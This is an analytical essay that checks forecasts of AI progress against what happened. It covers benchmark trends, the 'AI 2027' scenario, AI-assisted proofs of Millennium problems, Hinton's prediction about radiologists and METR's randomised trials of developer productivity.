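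Three of the panel's forecasts are about tests on which AI has since made a lot of progress. FrontierMath contains mathematical problems that might take a doctoral student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) contains difficult programming problems. The third test comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and measures how long a software task AI can complete.

| Test | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
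|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's task length | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The public's forecasts for FrontierMath were less accurate, with a median predicted score of 50% by 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then, and AI reached that level at least three years early.

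The programming result is just as striking, but it depends on very few problems. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the test set had 15 problems, and the best models had each solved one when the panel was asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five (33%). Todd, a member of the panel, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems. Each extra problem adds almost seven points, so a forecast of 14% for the following year was much too low, but not quite as foolish as the percentages make it look.

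### Which trend to extend

METR's test shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of trend. The best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. If that length doubles every seven months, the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it reaches

1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

by the end of the year, 8.4 months later. This is exactly the median expert's forecast. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. Todd predicted 6 hours, which is close to the 6.4 hours that a doubling every four months would give. In October he thought that his forecast was on course.

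Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often split the difference between the seven-month trend and the four-month trend, when the faster, four-month one was right. Choosing between the two doesn't require knowing how a transformer works.

The panel's longer-range forecast for the same test is harder to understand. Even at the slower doubling rate, models would reach eight-hour tasks in about September 2027. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' eight-month forecast had followed the trend, but their longer one in effect assumed that it would slow sharply. They may have had good reasons, such as limits on money or electricity, but the same assumption had made many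 earlier forecasts too low.

Todd's second mistake was not specific to AI. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow at a steady rate. The best FrontierMath score went from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% a year later, which multiplied the odds by 34. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached 91% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given 70%.

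That calculation looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time, because a forecaster had to judge where the trend began. OpenAI's o3 raised the score from 2% to 24% in December 2024, and a forecaster who started from 24% would have predicted 55% for September 2026.

### Computer scientists and economists agree

Computer scientists presumably know much more than economists about how language models work, but this knowledge hardly led to different forecasts in the panel. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance.

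These studies compare the groups' forecasts rather than their accuracy, but groups that give nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores whatever happens. Forecasts varied widely within each group, and more than they varied between groups.

The economists on the panel may have learned from the computer scientists. Economists read the news about AI, and much of what they know about its progress comes from people who build it. If so, the useful part of the computer scientists' knowledge is easy to pass on, and an outsider who reads their conclusions doesn't also need to learn how a network is trained.

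Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed too. Where they differed in the panel's early rounds, the experts expected slightly more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did, and their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. People who forecast as a hobby may be more willing to change their forecasts when events surprise them. In Steinhardt's contest, however, the researchers adjusted and the superforecasters didn't, so it isn't clear that either group learns faster.

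### Enthusiasts who forecast 2025

Some forecasters did much better than these panels on certain tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030.

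| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The enthusiasts' median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, a little high on one and too low on the other two. Their FrontierMath forecast was especially good. They expected AI to reach 40% by the end of 2025. More than half a year after they made that forecast, in August 2025, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the expert panel expected less than he did.

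Their success doesn't seem to come from deep knowledge of how models work, since most were early in their careers and more than a quarter reported no experience with AI. They followed the field closely and assumed AI would improve quickly. The review didn't compare the technically trained with the rest, so the engineers among them may have done best.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that people with the boldest view of the future always made the best forecasts. Someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe the tests leave out most of what people do at work.

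The enthusiasts were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### "AI 2027" runs behind schedule

The best-known detailed forecast of fast progress is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

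Some of the scenario's errors were large. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. But it underestimated revenue. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the leading company would have annual revenue of $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

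Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, but they don't appear to have favored themselves, at least in their choice of average. They grouped similar predictions and found that progress had averaged 65% of the pace they predicted. Counting each prediction separately would have raised that to 75%. The grade for METR's test depends on which version of their forecast one uses. Progress was slightly ahead of the curve from their central model, but only 66% as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

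Todd puts the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's and calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but forecasts that were too slow were often off by years. It also differs slightly from a forecast, because "AI 2027" described the course of events its authors thought most likely, while their median dates for the main milestones were later.

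### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the panel's median expert expects. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that these leaders, who have a reputation for hype, had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true within six to 18 months would have done well. Todd found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more.

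Todd isn't neutral, since he published an article in March 2025 arguing for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' publicity. He does report his own failures, including two panel forecasts that were far too low. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses a stricter method and reports much worse results for bold predictions, counting only one of five settled forecasts as a success. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to be extreme.

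The two verdicts differ partly because a forecast that has missed its date can still be more accurate than one whose date hasn't arrived. Suppose a chief executive predicts some ability by January 2026, a professor predicts it for January 2030, and it arrives in July 2026. A check in January 2026 would count the executive as wrong and the professor as right so far. But the executive was off by six months and the professor by three and a half years, so the executive's forecast was far more useful for planning.

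### Why did the optimists come closer?

Knowing how models work probably doesn't explain the company leaders' record, though they have this knowledge or employ people who do. The panel's computer scientists also know how models work, and they forecast much the same as economists. Neither Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, nor Lifland, who is best known as a forecaster, made his name by building models.

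Early access to models, like that of OpenAI's staff to GPT-4 in 2022, better explains the leaders' short-range forecasts. This advantage should fade quickly as forecasts look further ahead, because nobody yet has access to the models of 2029. Early access also can't explain every result, since Kokotajlo had left OpenAI about a year before "AI 2027" appeared, and the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's review had mostly never worked at a leading company. The panel's industry members didn't stand out either, but only 20 of the 76 worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to affect the group's median much.

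Company leaders have an incentive to make high forecasts whether or not they are true, because investors pay more for shares in a company they think is about to change the world. This is consistent with the leaders' forecasts having been too high. But leaders also have unusual power to make their predictions come true, which a professor making the same predictions lacks. When the head of a company predicts better programming models and then spends billions of dollars building them, the forecast is partly a plan.

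Simple optimism may explain much of the rest. Someone who always expects fast progress will look accurate only when progress is fast, and nearly all these results come from a single fast period. In the 2022 tournament, the experts who expected the most from carbon capture were the furthest from the truth. We would learn more from forecasts that AI would master some tests quickly and others slowly, because a general optimist would get the slow ones wrong. The scenario and the survey of enthusiasts allow a small check of this sort. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for revenue, so they were roughly right about the general speed of progress but not especially accurate about where it would be fastest.

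## Forecasts about open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and very few forecasters of any kind had expected this so soon. Forecasts about such problems are unusually easy to check because a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

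### What AI proved in 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*). This problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move.

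OpenAI wrote out its result in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Mathematicians have since argued about how much credit belongs to people and how much to AI. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), Buckmaster recalls comparing the moment to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov.

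Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that on 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem and the most famous open question in mathematics. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. There are 50,847,534 primes up to one billion, and a standard formula overestimates that count by about 1,700. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you are counting up to.

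Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Volunteers checked the proof within a day. They used two independent tools to confirm that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's main library, and they ran the proof through several checking programs written by different people in different programming languages (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

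### Almost every forecast was too late

Several groups had forecast these events. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about unsolved mathematical problems, and Todd gives their median date. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem (*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*) and when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström and Mowshowitz (2026) give the site's estimates for the Riemann hypothesis in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

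| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind in about 2054 |
| 225 Metaculus users | December 2024 | 40% chance that AI solves the next Millennium problem, whenever that happens |
| Expert panel | August–September 2025 | Chance that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
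| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s |
| Metaculus users | Days before the proof | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 |

The AI researchers' forecast failed in less than two years. The 40% from Metaculus looks much better, but the question was easier. Someone could expect nobody to solve a Millennium problem for 30 years and still think AI would solve the next one.

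Mowshowitz warns against taking the 2035 estimate too literally, because many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts. Those who were paying attention probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than 2035, but not in 2026.

Häggström also reports, from a post on social media, that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis about a month before the proof. This is weak evidence of what Tao believed, because the report is second-hand and doesn't include the question he was answering.

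The panel provides the best comparison between groups. Its second survey had answers from 277 experts (including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists), 58 superforecasters, and 1,022 members of the public. Although the groups differed greatly in what they knew about AI models, LEAP found that their forecasts were largely similar for all three dates. People disagreed mainly within groups. Among the experts, a quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

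### What the historical record would have predicted

Many of the panel's low forecasters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. That is a rate of about 4% a year. If it stayed the same, the chance of at least one more solution within t years would be

P = 1 − 0.96ᵗ

The survey took place about 2.3 years before the end of 2027, 5.3 years before the end of 2030 and 15.3 years before the end of 2040. For those dates, the formula gives 9%, 19% and 46%, while the panel's medians were 10%, 20% and 60%.

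The match for the first two dates may be a coincidence, since few panelists are likely to have done this calculation. But the panel in effect expected that, until 2030, AI would help solve these problems only about as often as people had solved them without AI. That was cautious, because a historical rate is a sensible starting point when nothing important has changed, and AI had gone from failing at school mathematics to winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about four years.

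Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped run the panel, thought even this rate was too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he notes that the seven problems are on average about a century old, so one solution is "not exactly rapid progress". He still gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median, for reasons unrelated to the historical record.

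### An event that happened but may not count

Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027 because he had read the rules for the panel's question, which count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says it is. The institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication and also requires general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. The gap was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved before 2026.

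The same forecasts therefore get opposite scores depending on which event one has in mind:

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Brier score if OpenAI's announcement counts | Brier score under the prize rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's median, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Under the prize rules, Mayland's 2% will be an excellent forecast. Some of the panel were forecasting how long the institute would take to recognise a solution, so the panel's 10% is an unreliable sign of how soon experts expected AI to solve such a problem. But the rules can't explain most of the error, because they leave enough time for a solution from 2026 to count by 2030, and the median forecast for 2030 was still only 20%. If the institute recognises OpenAI's solution by then, the median forecast will score 0.64 and Mayland's will score 0.36.

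The survey of AI researchers is another reason to think the rules mattered little. Its question was about AI solving a problem, with no prize committee involved, and the median answer was an even later date.

### Why the low forecasters expected a long wait

Murphy and colleagues also quote many of the panelists' written reasons. Several panelists who gave low forecasts argued from how language models work. Some thought that AI would need "entirely new architectures". One reasoned that if the solutions required insights absent from the training data, language models were "simply not up to the task", and expected a further delay before researchers turned to other approaches.

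That argument failed. Alpöge used Claude, which is a language model, so the field didn't have to give up on language models first. The version he used is unreleased, and it may contain a new idea that outsiders can't check for. But the high forecasters had expected improved versions of existing models to be enough when combined with tools such as Lean and human collaborators, which fairly describes how he worked.

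One panelist doubted that reinforcement learning could take a model beyond human experts, since someone must first create problems with a way to score the answers. This is a real obstacle for many tasks, because people may find it hard to judge a proposed solution to a problem that none of them can solve.

Mathematics largely avoids this obstacle. A program can check a Lean proof that nobody knew beforehand, so a developer can reward a model for proving something that no person has proved. Tao (2026), in his slides *Math 2.0*, lists this among the reasons that machine learning suits mathematics so well, along with the large amount of good mathematical writing in digital form and the lack of any need for physical experiments. The panelist understood how the training works and identified the right question about it, but apparently gave too little weight to the fact that a program can check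 a new proof.

Some panelists with high forecasts mentioned that proofs are checkable. Knowing how reinforcement learning works could therefore support either a low or high forecast, depending on what else the forecaster considered.

Other low forecasters stressed the difference between contests and research. A gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. They also noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath test. Todd made a similar mistake in thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

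Open problems do differ from test problems, but the difference caused almost no delay. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath's main set by September 2026, the same month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. A forecast that the Millennium problems would remain unsolved for years after AI mastered the test would have been wrong.

One panelist saw little economic incentive to build AI that could solve open problems in mathematics, which are much harder than most work that people pay for. According to Tao's slides, however, companies gave mathematics priority over other uses because AI could make quick progress there, and they invested massively in it. The panelist was therefore wrong about companies' priorities rather than about the models themselves.

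### What the high forecasters relied on

The high forecasters' favourite evidence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company was "close to solving" a Millennium problem with a team of mathematicians, and would do it in a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its solution first, on a date that differed from his forecast by about two months.

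This remark was also the biggest influence on Mayland's forecast. He described his task as deciding whether Hassabis was "a serious person". Nobody can know everything, he said, and he compared forecasters to filters for nonsense. He was surprised that others on the panel had not given the remark more weight. Forecasters had to judge the remark's source to use it well, but they did not need to understand how a neural network works.

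The low forecasters mostly ignored Hassabis or dismissed such statements as company publicity. One cited instead the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Both men were experts with a stake in the question. Hassabis wanted people to believe in his company's models, but unlike the Clay president, he also knew what those models were doing.

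Forecasters who gave high estimates also cited AI's results on the olympiad and FrontierMath. They extended a trend, as the most accurate forecasters of test scores had done. One forecaster became more optimistic after Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, posted in August 2025 that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics.

A few people outside the panel made bolder forecasts. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". According to Häggström, Marcus had also accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of misleading the public by suggesting that the company hoped AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis.

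Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who founded the AI mathematics company Harmonic, came very close in an interview. According to a rough transcript in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, they guessed 2026 for Navier–Stokes and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. They understood both mathematics and AI. But moments earlier they had guessed 2028 or 2029 for a Millennium problem in general, so getting the year right was partly luck.

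### Knowing mathematics and knowing models

A mathematician can say which techniques a problem seems to need and why earlier attempts failed. One panelist who gave a low forecast wrote, "I have domain expertise here as a mathematician", and judged that current AI could apply known techniques but that its new results would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". This may well have been an accurate description of the models of August 2025, but the mathematician made a bad forecast by concluding from it that the whole approach could not reach deep creativity.

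Knowing mathematics mainly helps people judge how hard a problem is for humans. Mayland tried to allow for this by considering Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A proof that needs thousands of difficult intermediate results could exhaust any mathematician, but a model can work through them without getting tired.

Tao had used the models far more than most mathematicians, and his opinion of them rose as they improved. Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, reports that in September 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". In March 2026 he called the models then available "ready for primetime". If he did suggest 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis in October, even expert knowledge of mathematics and long experience with the models were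 not enough to foresee what happened in the next two months.

Testing the newest model would also have misled people. In August 2026 Howlett wrote a Scientific American article headlined *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a new result on a related question. An observer could reasonably have taken this as evidence that a proof was years away, but one came three months later.

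There had been other warnings by then. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July, Roytburg (2026) reported on an AI solution to a century-old problem in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. The Metaculus estimated date for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s that month.

A few people had much better information. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge gives a timeline that starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. In the four days before the announcement, Metaculus users were still forecasting 2035. A colleague who knew about the events in Alpöge's timeline could have forecast a proof in 2026 with near certainty, without understanding number theory or neural networks.

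Claude's own forecast was no better than the public's. Mowshowitz describes someone asking Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". When it later reviewed its mistakes, it said the largest was not treating the question as a hint that the proof might already exist.

Within a week of the proof, the implied chance on a prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. This Millennium problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The traders had learned what Claude had done but almost nothing new about how it works. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

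### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 had not solved

People inside AI companies have also overstated what their models have done. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists the more than a thousand problems Erdős left behind and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced online that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

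Bloom replied that Weil's post badly misrepresented what had happened. On Bloom's website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing solutions, some of them in obscure papers. Weil deleted the post. The search was still useful, since Bloom had missed those papers, but it was not the achievement Weil had announced.

OpenAI's staff knew much more than Bloom about how GPT-5 worked, but they couldn't use that knowledge to judge whether a solution was new. For that they needed to know what mathematicians had already published and what "open" meant on Bloom's website. They could have found out by asking Bloom, but a company competing with rivals has a strong reason to announce good news quickly.

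Seven months after this embarrassment, AI disproved the 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. So it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier episode that language models only retrieve what people have already written, and that later claims of new mathematics would turn out the same way. Nature also reports that a GPT model solved problem 1196 on Bloom's list, a question Erdős posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Several commenters said that mathematicians had usually begun by translating the problem into the language of probability. GPT worked with it in its original form, so it can't simply have copied the usual approach.

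### Proofs that nobody has understood

Perhaps forecasters who expected a long wait had a different achievement in mind. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be more than a correct chain of steps. Mathematicians have traditionally been able to grasp a proof, explain it to each other and use its ideas elsewhere. Someone who follows a proof can believe the theorem for their own reasons, without having to trust anyone, but nobody can do this by reading 17 million lines of code.

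Other people close to mathematics share part of this view. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) writes that solving problems was always a proxy for the real goal of human understanding. He suggests giving mathematicians academic credit for explanations that make a result seem natural, as they have traditionally been given for new proofs. Tao makes the same point about proxies in his slides.

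This is a good argument about what mathematicians should value, but a weak defence of the forecasts. The panel's organisers had specified in advance that help would count as substantial only if five specialists in the field agreed that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The specialists did not have to find it illuminating. The forecasters who gave low estimates also mostly argued that AI couldn't find a solution at all, not that it would find one people couldn't follow.

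The low forecasters may still be right that a solution would require new concepts. Alpöge says that the proof contains new ideas, some from him and some from Claude. He chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that one of its suggestions would make "fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs". If he is right, the problem did need new concepts, and the low forecasters' mistake was to think that a language model could not supply them.

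The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, perhaps immediately. According to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*, Tao said that understanding the proof would take time and that a human collaborator could help. The objection also doesn't apply to every result. Tao could explain why GPT's solution to problem 1196 was interesting: it implicitly linked whole numbers and probability.

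Forecasts with stricter conditions are easier to defend. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), Metaculus asks when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from only 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof doesn't meet these conditions, because Alpöge guided Claude and published the result himself.

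## Forecasts about radiologists and programmers

Hardly anyone expected AI to solve famous math problems as early as 2026. But when insiders have predicted how AI would affect jobs, they have more often expected too much too soon. Their best-known forecasts are about programmers and radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026).

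Hinton was reasoning from neural networks' recent success at recognising what a photograph shows, since a scan is also an image. According to The Decoder, he expected networks to overtake radiologists because of their broader experience. A network can learn from far more scans than a doctor sees in a career. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, says the argument seemed compelling at the time. He recalls no objection from the others on stage, who included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton.

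Radiologists have done well since then. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Mayo is one very successful hospital, so its hiring may not be typical. But Quiroz-Gutierrez gives radiologists' average salary in 2025 as $571,000, which suggests that hospitals still need them.

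Radiologists use AI. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who helped build software for examining kidney images, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each one. She still interprets the scans herself.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

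The narrower forecast is easier to defend, but it doesn't support the advice to stop training radiologists. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Even if software had beaten radiologists at reading every kind of scan by 2021, ending their training would have made sense only if they did little besides read scans. Training takes years, so a country that took the advice in 2016 would have begun to run short of new radiologists at about the time Hinton expected AI to replace them. A doctor who was at university when Hinton spoke describes in The New Republic being in the second year of specialist training eight years later.

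### The rest of a radiologist's job

Radiologists also help decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors, and carry out procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

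Suppose reading images takes half of a radiologist's time. Software that doubles the speed of reading lets the radiologist handle a third more patients. Even software that reads instantly only lets the radiologist handle twice as many. If doctors order more scans because results come back sooner, hospitals may need as many radiologists as before.

Hospitals also have legal reasons to keep radiologists. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient knows whom to hold responsible. A hospital that let software read scans alone might itself be liable, so it could prefer to have a doctor sign each report even if the software made fewer mistakes. Regulators also tend to approve scan-reading software for particular uses, such as flagging a suspected stroke, so a hospital would need many such products to cover what one radiologist can look for.

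Software may also do worse at a hospital whose scans it wasn't trained on. Suppose one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds. A network trained there can learn that images from this machine often show pneumonia. That shortcut improves its score on other images from the same hospital, but it will produce false alarms at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

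Someone who knows how networks learn could have foreseen this last problem, because training rewards any pattern that reduces errors, even if it is unrelated to disease. But they would also have needed to know how hospitals differ to predict how serious the problem would be. Knowing how networks learn would have helped even less with understanding liability or how radiologists spend the day.

### Sixteen programmers and a coin toss

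AI researchers should find programming easier to forecast than radiology, because most of them write programs themselves. METR tested their expectations in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

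The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked. METR paid them $150 an hour.

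Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result. The machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities. Everyone received a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
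| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The machine-learning experts presumably knew far more than the economists about how Claude worked, but the two groups' forecasts were almost identical. The developers, who knew the projects, came somewhat closer. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. Like everyone else, though, they expected AI to save time, when in fact it slowed them down.

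The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true effect could have been close to zero, but a 38% saving is very unlikely.

The likely causes lay as much in the work as in the model. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of how each project did things. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues consider this part of the analysis speculative because they had too little data to test each cause separately.

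After many hours of using AI, the developers still believed it had saved them time. They never saw how long the same task would have taken without it, so ordinary use gave them little chance to discover their mistake. Familiarity with a model's behaviour can teach someone which requests it handles well without showing them whether it speeds up their work.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

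The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools that August and published the results in February (METR 2026). The 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, submitted over 800 tasks. The ten original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

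METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

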